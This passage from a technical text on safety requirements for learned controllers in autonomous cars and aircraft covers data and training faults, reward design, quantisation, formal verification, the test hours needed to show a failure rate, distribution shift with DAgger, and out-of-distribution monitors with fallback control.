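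The faults reported in the interviews differed greatly from those found in the artefacts. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, whereas the artefacts contained one case of wrong labels and no cases of too little data. The most frequent fault in the artefacts was data in the wrong shape, which often stops the program immediately. A developer who looks only at the project's bug tracker will therefore miss many of the faults that matter most for safety.

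The counts measure how often people mentioned a fault, which may differ from how often it causes a failure. None of the 15 categories concerns a reward function. The taxonomy also omits faults that alter a network's weights after training, although converting a network for an embedded processor often alters them. The taxonomy is a good checklist for data and training, but a specification for an embedded controller needs to cover more.

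### The stated requirement

The example requirement makes the car brake at 6 m/s² or more when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, but a controller that always brakes this hard would also comply. The fault is an omission from the specification, and the error is a braking command on a clear road, where the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The specification needs a second rule: when the lane is clear for 150 metres and the car is at or below its set speed, the controller shall not command a deceleration above 2 m/s². This rule needs its own tolerated rate.

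*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys how people write such requirements and finds little work on deriving them systematically from the requirements on the whole system. Even AMLAS, an established assurance method for learned components, lacks detailed guidance on writing these requirements.

Learned components are hard to specify partly because their concepts come from examples. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely enough for a detector, so Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specification, which Salay and Czarnecki proposed. The developer writes down whatever can be stated precisely and relies on runtime monitoring for the rest. How much specification is enough remains an open question.

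Robustness has no agreed formal definition either. Many requirements cover only one kind of disturbance, such as image noise, and ignore the conditions in which the system operates. One group of researchers proposed that if a human driver can still recognise an object in a distorted image, the network should too.

The survey also covers the links between requirements at different levels, which retraining can break because the network changes while the documents stay the same. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest *satisfaction arguments*, written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one. The stopping-distance calculation for the example car is a small satisfaction argument, since it links the required braking to avoiding the collision.

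Common performance measures are a poor substitute for such an argument. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, does not translate directly into safety, because missing a lorry lowers recall whether or not it causes a crash. If the car misses the lorry in a single image at 300 metres, it has plenty of time to find it in the next. If it misses the lorry for a full second at 100 metres, it crashes, because it has 70 metres left and needs 75 to stop.

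Most of the survey's examples concern perception. In one respect, a controller is easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, because physics often determines which commands are safe. But a controller that works directly from camera images has the same problem as the detector, because it also learns concepts such as "a stationary vehicle blocks the lane" from examples.

### The data

If the camera's clock and the pedal sensor's clock differ by half a second, the recordings pair each braking command with a view from the wrong place. At 30 m/s, the error is 15 metres. If the network learns to brake that much too late, the example car's 19-metre margin shrinks to 4 metres. A checkable requirement is that the two clocks shall agree to within 20 milliseconds in every recording. Testers can confirm this with a light that flashes in front of the camera when someone presses the pedal.

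Checking labels by eye can be unreliable. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. A requirement for a second person to check the labels should therefore define what counts as a wrong label, for example one from a recording in which the driver brakes too late to stop in time at a deceleration of 6 m/s².

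To guard against missing data, a requirement can set a minimum number of separate drives for each combination of weather, light and speed in the operating domain. This is better than a simple count of images, which can mislead because ten thousand images from one foggy morning are nearly identical.

Humbatova and colleagues also list faulty splits between training and test data. This fault is especially harmful because it hides other faults. If the team assigns individual images to the two sets at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images taken a tenth of a second earlier, and the measured error rate will be too low. The requirement is that images from the same drive shall not appear in both sets.

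The developer can check the acceptance test itself by planting faults. For instance, the developer could train a second network on a copy of the data with 5% of the braking commands removed, and confirm that that network fails the test. Existing sets of artificial faults are too narrow for this purpose, because Humbatova and colleagues found a match for only six of the 92 real fault types.

### The reward or loss

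In training by imitation, the *loss* is the number that the training program tries to make small, usually a measure of the distance between the network's commands and the recorded ones. A common choice is the average squared difference. Suppose a network also steers, and half the recorded drivers avoid an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left and half by steering 10 degrees right. For a steering angle *u*, the average squared difference is

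½(*u* − 10)² + ½(*u* + 10)² = *u*² + 100,

which is smallest when *u* is zero. The best command by this measure sends the car straight into the obstacle, even though every recording is correct. A checkable requirement is that wherever the recordings contain two distinct manoeuvres, testers shall confirm that the network's command belongs to one of them.

A reward function can encourage unsafe behaviour if its collision penalty is too small. Suppose it gives one point per second at 30 m/s, proportionally less at lower speeds, and deducts 100 points for a collision. A policy that slows to 24 m/s in rain loses 120 points over a ten-minute run. A policy that stays at 30 m/s and crashes just before the end loses only about 100, so training favours the policy that crashes.

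Raising the penalty to 200 would correct that comparison, but the car would still score higher by risking rarer crashes. If keeping its speed makes the car crash in one run out of 10,000, the average penalty is 0.02 points a run. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 1.2 million points for slowing down to score higher on average. Few simulated runs would contain such a crash, so the training program would have little data to learn from.

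This suggests two requirements. The developer shall score a fixed set of reference runs with the reward function and show that no run with a safety violation scores higher than a run without one. The developer shall also calculate the crash rate at which cautious behaviour stops earning more reward than risky behaviour, and show that it is below the tolerated rate. If no workable penalty achieves this, a limit outside the network has to enforce the rule.

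### The training run

Training can produce a bad network even when the data are correct and the reward is sound. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 altered accuracy by up to 10% to 15%. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Another developer had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong position, and the program still ran. In a controller, the resulting error is a set of weights that give poor commands in some situations, with no warning.

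Chance also affects the result, because training usually starts from random weights. If a team trains 20 networks and picks the one with the best test result, some of that network's advantage is probably luck. The team shall therefore choose among networks on one set of drives and run the acceptance test on another that it has not yet used. It shall also record the data version, program version, settings and random seed of each training run, so that someone else can repeat it.

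Little research addresses accidental development faults. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 against the properties that software should have under IEC 61508, an international functional-safety standard. Correctness and fault tolerance were among the most studied. Few papers dealt with repeatability, and none focused on defining the test configuration precisely.

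### Conversion to the embedded processor

Developers usually train a network on a large computer with 32-bit numbers. To save memory and time, they may then *quantise* it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values. Eight bits give 256 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. In the worst case, a neuron with 64 inputs, each between 0 and 1, could be off by 0.25. Later layers may enlarge or cancel this error.

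Overflow can turn a large positive command into a large negative one. The product of two 8-bit numbers between −127 and 127 can reach 16,129. Three such products can add up to 48,387, but a signed 16-bit register holds at most 32,767. On many processors the sum wraps round to −17,149. In a car this could turn hard braking into acceleration.

The code surrounding the network can also differ from the code used in training. If the training program supplied speed in metres per second and the car supplies it in kilometres per hour, the network receives 108 instead of 30.

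In a timing fault, the command is correct but late. If the network misses its deadline, the actuator keeps applying the previous command. A car moving at 30 m/s and receiving ten commands a second travels another 3 metres on old information each time a deadline is missed. Cao and colleagues' small networks finish well before their deadlines, but a camera network on a shared processor may have far less time to spare.

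Three requirements cover these faults. On a fixed set of recorded sensor inputs, the commands from the car's processor shall differ from those of the tested network by no more than 0.1 m/s². An analysis of the largest possible sums shall show that no register can overflow. The longest time from sensor reading to command, with every other program on the processor running, shall be less than 80% of the control period. Testers should run the acceptance test on the converted network, since that network will drive the car.

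### Proving a property of the network

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification can prove that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated region. This guarantee is a safety contract for the network alone.

A tiny example network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output *y*. Each neuron is a ReLU, a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The first neuron receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and *y* is the sum of their outputs. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

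The verifier calculates a range for each of the two neurons. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so *y* seems to lie between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. However, the two neurons can never be active at the same time. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one neuron is off in each half, and *y* lies between 0 and 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. This range calculation is called *bound propagation*, and repeated splitting is called *branch and bound*. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so large networks are hard to verify.

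ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, became the standard test case for neural network verification after developers replaced its tables with 45 networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its five inputs describe the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property might be that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

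Researchers wrote ten properties for the original 2017 study. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Verification times in that study ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

### Proving that the closed loop is safe

Two aircraft can collide even if a network satisfies all ten properties, because a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move. Clavière and colleagues therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together by calculating the system's *reachable states*, the states it could get into from a given start.

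1. They start with a box, a small range of positions and headings for the other aircraft when it first comes within sensor range.
2. A simulation with guaranteed error limits calculates a larger box that contains every state the aircraft could reach in the next second.
3. Bound propagation finds every advisory that the network could give for the states in the box at the start of that second.
4. If several advisories are possible, the calculation follows each of them. It merges similar boxes so that it never has more than five to follow.
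5. The steps repeat until the other aircraft has left sensor range. If no box along the way overlaps the 500-foot collision circle, the starting box is safe.

They divided the possible encounters into 198,764 boxes of starting states. Whenever a proof failed, they split the box into eight and tried again, at most twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe.

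The other 9.7% are not necessarily dangerous, because each calculated box contains some states that the aircraft could never reach, and one of these may overlap the collision circle. Coverage was lowest, around 75%, when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state without a proof.

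For simplicity, the proof assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, so the system uses only five of its 45 networks. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the aircraft carrying the system begins each turn instantly. A requirement that cites such a proof should list these assumptions, along with how the developer checked each one.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

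The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verification tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47, so the networks break some of the properties researchers wrote for them. The best tools used bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

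Verifiers can also handle small closed loops. One 2026 problem set came from control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has a *safety certificate*, a second network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. If both hold, the system stays safe indefinitely, and nobody has to trace its path over time. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

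Proofs about camera images remain much harder, and most cover only tiny changes to a particular picture. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, that labelled 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that the label stayed correct when each pixel changed by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct for 35%. The best tool settled 38 of 60 queries that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

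A proof about one picture establishes little about lorries in general, because nobody can describe "all images of a lorry across the road" as a range of pixel values. One problem set, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, avoids this limitation by using a second network to generate the runway image from the aircraft's position. The verifier can then cover a range of positions, but the proof applies only to generated images.

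A developer of the hypothetical car could reasonably require a proof for a small network that receives distance and speed from radar, but will have to rely mainly on testing for a network that works from camera images.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property, inputs and model of the physical system. One competition problem models a drone's dynamics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A proof of stability for that system might not hold for a real drone if the approximation is poor.

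The verifier may also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner did so once, and the worst tool did so 955 times. A requirement should therefore specify that two independently written verifiers must agree. Some researchers are working on verifiers that output a proof for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make such proofs compulsory.

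Even a correct proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier's result can hold for this network but not for the deployed one. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the format has too few digits to hold 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting first gives 1 again. A processor that adds a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore produce a different command from the same weights.

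Their most striking demonstrations use networks built to misbehave on particular hardware. Accidental differences will usually be small, and they may not matter for a controller that sets a brake force. They matter more for ACAS Xu, where a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores and replace a left turn with a right turn. Ladner and colleagues ran into the same problem when they checked counterexamples, and had to create a separate category for those that were valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

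One solution is to prove the property with a margin. If analysis shows that conversion can change a command by at most 0.1 m/s², the developer proves that the ideal network always brakes at 6.1 m/s² or more to meet a requirement of 6 m/s². Another solution is to use fixed-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues note that developers can then keep the rounding error within known limits.

### How many hours a failure rate requires

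Testing can cover the real network on the real processor, including everything a proof leaves out. Its weakness is that demonstrating a low failure rate requires a large amount of testing.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

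e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 hours of operation without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the controller's failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour. Claiming a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour at the same confidence requires about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours.

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 cars running day and night |
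|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | about 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | about 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the test must be more than 50% longer to meet the same bound. Retraining resets the count to zero, and the test hours must contain the same mix of conditions as real use. Simulation can supply many more hours, but the developer must show that failures are as frequent in the simulator as on the road.

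A rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour is therefore not a useful acceptance test for the network alone. A formal proof does not easily solve this problem. Even if every starting state were equally likely, proving 90.3% of them safe would still allow a failure probability of up to 9.7% per encounter.

The developer can instead set a failure rate that testers can check and build the system so that this rate is sufficient. The example requirement's 30,000 test encounters come from the same formula. If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane once in 1,000 hours of driving, the limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters corresponds to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. If a separate radar check misses one such vehicle in 100, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

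The multiplication is valid only if a network failure does not make the radar more likely to fail. Heavy rain could affect both at once. Zhang and Li found no study that focused on such common causes. The requirement should therefore set a limit for the radar's misses in encounters where the network has failed, and state the confidence level and the mix of conditions for both tests. Testers can collect these encounters by replaying the network's known failures with the radar running.

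## Operating conditions that differ from training

The example car's limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters holds only for the mix of conditions in its acceptance test. A condition that the testers covered, such as fog, may be more common on the road than they assumed. The car may also meet something absent from its training and test drives. The controller itself can also move the car into positions that no recorded driver was ever in. These problems call for different evidence, whether or not anyone classes the shift in conditions as a fault.

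### A known condition becomes more common

Suppose the testers divide the operating domain into conditions such as clear weather, rain and fog. For each condition *c*, let *p*_test(*c*) be its share of the test encounters, *p*_use(*c*) its share of real encounters, and *f*(*c*) the probability that the controller fails in such an encounter. The overall failure probabilities are

F_test = Σ *p*_test(*c*) × *f*(*c*) and F_use = Σ *p*_use(*c*) × *f*(*c*).

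If no condition is more than *w* times as frequent in use as in testing, each term of the second sum is at most *w* times the matching term of the first. Therefore

F_use ≤ *w* × F_test.

If fog made up 0.1% of the tests but makes up 10% of use, *w* is 100, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ in testing can become 10⁻³ in use. This worst case occurs when the controller fails only in fog. It then fails in 1% of fog encounters, which gives 10⁻⁵ in testing and 10⁻³ in use. A controller that fails equally often in all weather would have the same failure probability in use as in testing.

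The bound assumes that *f*(*c*) stays the same. If visibility was 120 metres in the test fog and 40 metres in the real fog, "fog" is two conditions, and the testers covered only one. The conditions therefore need narrow definitions.

Rare conditions also leave the testers with little evidence. If fog occurs in 0.1% of 30,000 test encounters, only 30 happen in fog. If the controller passes all 30, the 3/*n* rule shows only that its failure rate in fog is below about 10%. If 10% of real encounters happen in fog, the overall failure rate could be 1%, a hundred times the car's limit. This calculation also assumes that the new share of fog is known exactly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same assumption about operating frequencies in its certification method and leaves uncertainty in them to future work.

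*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to update the estimate when the mix changes. It estimates the failure probability for a condition with *t* tests and no failures as 1/(*t* + 2), then multiplies this by the condition's share of use. For the 30,000 encounters above, the total is 0.0065% with the test mix and 0.32% once fog rises to 10%. Another 3,000 fog tests without a failure would lower the 0.32% to 0.0063%. These average estimates are less cautious than a 95% bound, but they show the developer which tests to add.

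### O'Brien and colleagues' measure

A tester who knows where the failures occurred can predict the new failure rate instead of only bounding it. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) does this for a trained network. As in the earlier rain example, it weights the failure rate in each region of the operating domain by how often that region would occur in use. It also separates harmful failures from harmless ones, in which the network doesn't finish its task, and defines "machine learning dependability" as the probability that the network finishes without causing harm.

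In their simulation, a robot has 100 seconds to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crosses its path. Each second, a small network trained by reinforcement learning moves the robot 5 inches forwards or backwards. Runs differ only in the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 tests with all values equally likely, the robot succeeded in 90.35% of runs, harmlessly missed the goal in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%.

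O'Brien and colleagues divided the range of each number into ten parts, which gave 1,000 regions, and predicted the results for four other mixes of conditions. Every prediction came within two percentage points of what they then observed. All the collisions had occurred with goals at least 38.47 inches away. In one of the four mixes, every goal is between 30 and 50 inches away, which makes these distant goals 2.5 times as frequent. The collision rate should therefore rise to about 13.7%, the most that the bound allows.

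An error of two percentage points may be acceptable when comparing designs, but it is far too large for a limit of one in 10,000. The method also assumes that a few known numbers describe everything that affects the outcome, which isn't true of camera images. Even with only six numbers, dividing the range of each into ten parts produces a million regions.

The same paper reports a 700-fold fall in harmful failures. Only distant goals had led to collisions, so O'Brien and colleagues capped the goal distance that the network received at 37.97 inches. The robot kept moving after reaching this false goal, so it could still reach the real one, and it now tended to wait for the obstacle to pass. Collisions fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, and successes rose to 95.19%. The experiment supports putting a simple limit around a network with a known weakness. But the researchers wrote the cap by hand for a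 failure they had already found, and they didn't test whether it would work as well outside the mix of conditions that had revealed that failure.

### Conditions that nobody tested

For a condition that never occurred in testing, *p*_test(*c*) is zero, so no value of *w* satisfies the inequality. If such conditions make up a share *q* of real encounters, the bound becomes

F_use ≤ *w* × F_test + *q*,

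because the controller might fail in every one of them. More tests in clear weather can reduce F_test but do nothing about *q*. O'Brien and colleagues' measure has the same gap, since it needs at least one test in every region.

The developer can test more conditions, or exclude them from the operating domain and use a runtime monitor to detect them. If the monitor misses a share *m* of encounters with excluded conditions and the fallback controller handles the rest, the last term falls to *q* × *m*. Suppose the example car's domain excludes fog, but one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog. Missing 10% of these would use up the whole limit of one violation in 10,000, while missing 1% would use a tenth of it. If the monitor missed none in 300 fog tests, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%.

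### Why imitation errors compound

Tests on recorded drives cannot reveal a shift in operating conditions that the controller causes. The tester compares the network's command for each recorded image with the driver's, but the network's command has no effect on the next image. On the road, the network's commands change where the car goes and therefore what the camera views next. If the network lets the car drift half a metre to the left, the camera views the road from a position where nobody recorded any data, and the network's next command is less reliable.

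Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose the network errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert also met, and a run lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, one error takes the network somewhere unfamiliar, and it errs at every remaining step. An error at the first step then costs *T* steps, an error at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of errors is about

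ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and colleagues give the slightly looser bound *T*²ε, and cite problems in which errors really do grow quadratically.

At ten commands a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of wrong commands would be 0.0006 if errors had no effect on later inputs. In the worst case it is 0.18, or 300 times as high. A two-minute drive raises the worst case to 0.72.

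### Collecting data under the learned controller

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), adds training data from the situations into which the network gets itself.

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first network on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and the expert supplies the correct command for each situation it reaches.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new network.
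4. The process repeats, and the developer keeps the network that performs best in validation.

The bound then becomes roughly *uT*ε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available controller on all the collected situations and *u* is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and errors grow only in proportion to *T*. On an icy bend, where a single wrong command may put the car off the road even if the expert takes over, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic in *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert.

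The proof also requires the training loss to be strongly convex, which is generally not true for deep networks. Ross and colleagues used simple linear controllers. One steered a kart in a video game from small images, five times a second, on a track with no barriers. When they trained it only on a human player's laps, more laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round of training, the kart had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In a second game, the character trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get away.

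DAgger has since become standard in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). For a car, the early rounds belong in a simulator or on a test track, because the network will make mistakes. DAgger also falls outside the certification process Delseny and colleagues describe, which covers only data collected independently of the learner's decisions.

### When commands are continuous

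Counting errors works when a controller chooses between left and right. A braking command is a number, and a network will hardly ever match the driver's exactly, so the relevant measure is how much small deviations grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away on their own, if the network is a smooth function from the current state to a single command. If the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth.

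These are worst cases the researchers constructed for the proof, and a particular car may behave much better. They also show that ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) recommends spreading out the data by adding random noise to the expert's commands during recording, so that the data include corrections. On one simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, one such method, sometimes did worse than simple noise.

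Zhang and colleagues also analyse *action chunking*, in which the network issues several commands at once and the system carries them all out before taking another observation. This prevents exponential growth in systems that are stable on their own, but it would be a poor choice for the example car. A chunk of eight commands lasts 0.8 seconds, so the car could travel 24 metres before responding to a lorry 100 metres away. It then needs 75 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 1 metre, and the delay breaks the guarantee of braking within 0.2 seconds.

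### Lippi's experiment with a network in the loop

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies what happens when a network trained offline starts to influence the system that supplied its data. If the network's weights are slightly wrong, its commands can move the plant away from the intended path. In the simplest case, the network's error pushes the state by *e* at every step, and the control loop keeps a fraction φ of any deviation from one step to the next. The state then settles *e*/(1 − φ) away from where it should be, which is ten times *e* when φ = 0.9. This calculation holds only close to the intended path.

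Lippi tested the idea on a simulated joint, loosely modelled on a wearable robot, that becomes stiffer the further it moves. A conventional controller kept it stable while the program recorded 150 samples of small movements with an amplitude of 0.3 radians. The stiffening barely showed in the data at that amplitude. Lippi trained a network with eight hidden neurons on the recordings and used it to adjust the conventional controller's commands during much larger movements. In some runs the weights stayed fixed, and in others the network kept learning, with a limit on the size of each update.

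With fixed weights, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the average squared tracking error for only the 36 stable runs.

| Controller | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With fixed network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning | 0.004 |
| With network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With network that learns too fast, with no limit on updates | 19.3 |

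The fixed network's apparent improvement does not account for the 64 missing runs. An acceptance test should therefore count every run that goes out of control as a violation rather than leave it out of an average.

Lippi takes the results as support for continued learning, but the experiment doesn't isolate the shift in operating conditions that the controller itself causes, because the required movements also became larger when the network took over. Training on larger movements might have prevented many of the failures. A classical adaptive controller, whose simpler mathematical form permits a stability guarantee, reached an error of 0.006, nearly as low as the learning network's. The last row of the table shows that learning in service can also fail badly.

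For a car whose network learns to drive by imitation, part of the training data shall come from situations that the network itself reached, with corrections from an expert. The acceptance test shall let the network drive complete runs, including some that begin with the car off its usual path.

### An operating domain that the car can measure

"No fog" is a poor limit for an operating domain because two engineers may disagree about whether a morning is foggy. "Visibility of at least 150 metres" is better, provided the specification defines how the car measures visibility and how large the error may be. Each limit should refer to something the car can check while driving. If the car can't check for a condition, such as ice on the road, the developer has to test the controller on ice or keep the car off it by other means.

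The specification also needs the expected frequency of each condition and a maximum value of *w*. If it allows *w* to reach 3, testing must show at most one violation in 30,000 encounters, a third of the car's limit. By the 3/*n* rule, this requires 90,000 encounters without a violation instead of 30,000. Alternatively, the testers can run more tests in fog and weight the results by fog's expected frequency. Once cars are in service, the manufacturer should compare their logs with the assumed frequencies and add tests if *w* exceeds its maximum.

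### How well detectors work

A visibility sensor can check a stated limit, but it won't detect a new type of vehicle. For unforeseen conditions, developers use out-of-distribution detectors, which are programs that measure how far current data differ from data recorded in normal operation. The network's own confidence is not a safe substitute, because Mohseni and colleagues report that it does not fully represent uncertainty and cannot guarantee that failures are predicted.

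A detector calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as the moment of the first alarm, and the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm during a run that would have succeeded. Others count false alarms per step, so the same percentage can mean far more alarms. At ten steps a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step means 1,800 false alarms an hour.

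*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and controlling a humanoid, with ten trained controllers for each task. The main comparison used noisy readings, readings that dropped to zero, a sudden change in the range of the readings, and a stuck actuator. The paper's own detector, ACTI, learns how the state normally changes after each command and measures how poorly new changes fit that pattern, averaged over 20 steps.

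| Detector | False alarms per normal step, when catching 95% of disturbed steps | Average delay (steps) | Computing time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM, a group of networks that predict the next state | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| One network that predicts the next state | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Distance from the average normal state | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
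| Rate at which nearby paths diverge | 82.9% | 225.3 | 14.7 |

The delays are for a stricter threshold, at which each detector raises an alarm on about 5% of normal steps. At ten steps a second, a delay of 11.1 steps is 1.1 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 33 metres. ACTI also learns to predict each change in reverse, but this had no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version without it. Averaging over more steps made detection more accurate but slower.

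Some disturbances were hard for every detector. When observations arrived a few steps late, ACTI scored about 0.68 on two of the tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A late observation looks normal because it was correct a moment ago. In the car, a late image could show an empty road when there is now a lorry on it.

Eight of the 15 detectors also appeared to find disturbances in runs that had none. Their outputs drifted during each run, so the later part looked abnormal compared with the earlier part. Mittag and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each disturbed run with a normal run at the same point in the run. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an earlier comparison of eight detectors on the landing task, this correction lowered one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54.

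Tests on physical robots are rarer. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs 50 times a second for a humanoid robot. In 78 hardware trials, it detected 89% of the abnormal cases. If the example car's monitor also missed 11% of abnormal cases and one encounter in 1,000 happened in fog, the misses alone could exceed the limit of one violation in 10,000.

Results are often worse for large robot controllers that work from images and written instructions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five standard detectors on one such controller. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures they caught and the share of successes they did not flag) was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of the difficulty may be that a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones.

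*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports better detection from Sentinel, a monitor that combines two methods. Sentinel caught every failure in one set of tests, but false alarms rose to 13%. One of the methods uses a general-purpose vision-language model to assess whether the robot is succeeding. Given only a single image, the models tested correctly recognised at most 7% of successful runs.

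None of these results covers a car in fog, so the developer has to test the monitor on the car itself. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on separate normal data and then measuring false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

### Time to react and the fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can still prevent the accident. Let *D* be the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible, *v* the car's speed, *a* its braking deceleration, *t*_d the detection time and *t*_h the time for the handover and the first braking command. The car stops in time if

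*v* × (*t*_d + *t*_h) + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*.

The earlier fog requirement allows one second for detection when visibility falls below 150 metres. With 0.2 seconds for the handover, a car at 30 m/s travels 36 metres before it brakes and another 75 while stopping. The total of 111 metres leaves a margin of 39. But if the car enters a fog bank and visibility falls to 100 metres before the monitor reacts, the car hits the lorry. Preventing this would require detection within about 0.63 seconds, and a detection that comes too late counts as a miss. The requirement therefore has to state how quickly visibility may fall, and the developer has to check that figure against measurements of real fog.

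The fallback controller must not depend on whatever caused the alarm. In fog, it could use radar to watch for obstacles while it slows the car. The controller should keep to the earlier clear-lane limit of 2 m/s² unless the radar detects something. Stopping in the lane is also a poor choice because the car becomes a stationary obstacle for the next driver. If visibility hovers around 150 metres, control could pass back and forth every few seconds, so the network should regain control only after conditions have clearly improved.

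*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* did not test a handover to a fallback controller, and a good detection score cannot replace such a test. Testers should trigger the handover at the highest permitted speed and in the positions where the network tends to go wrong, because a fallback controller that can take over during a steady cruise may fail under those conditions. The following requirements for fog use illustrative figures.

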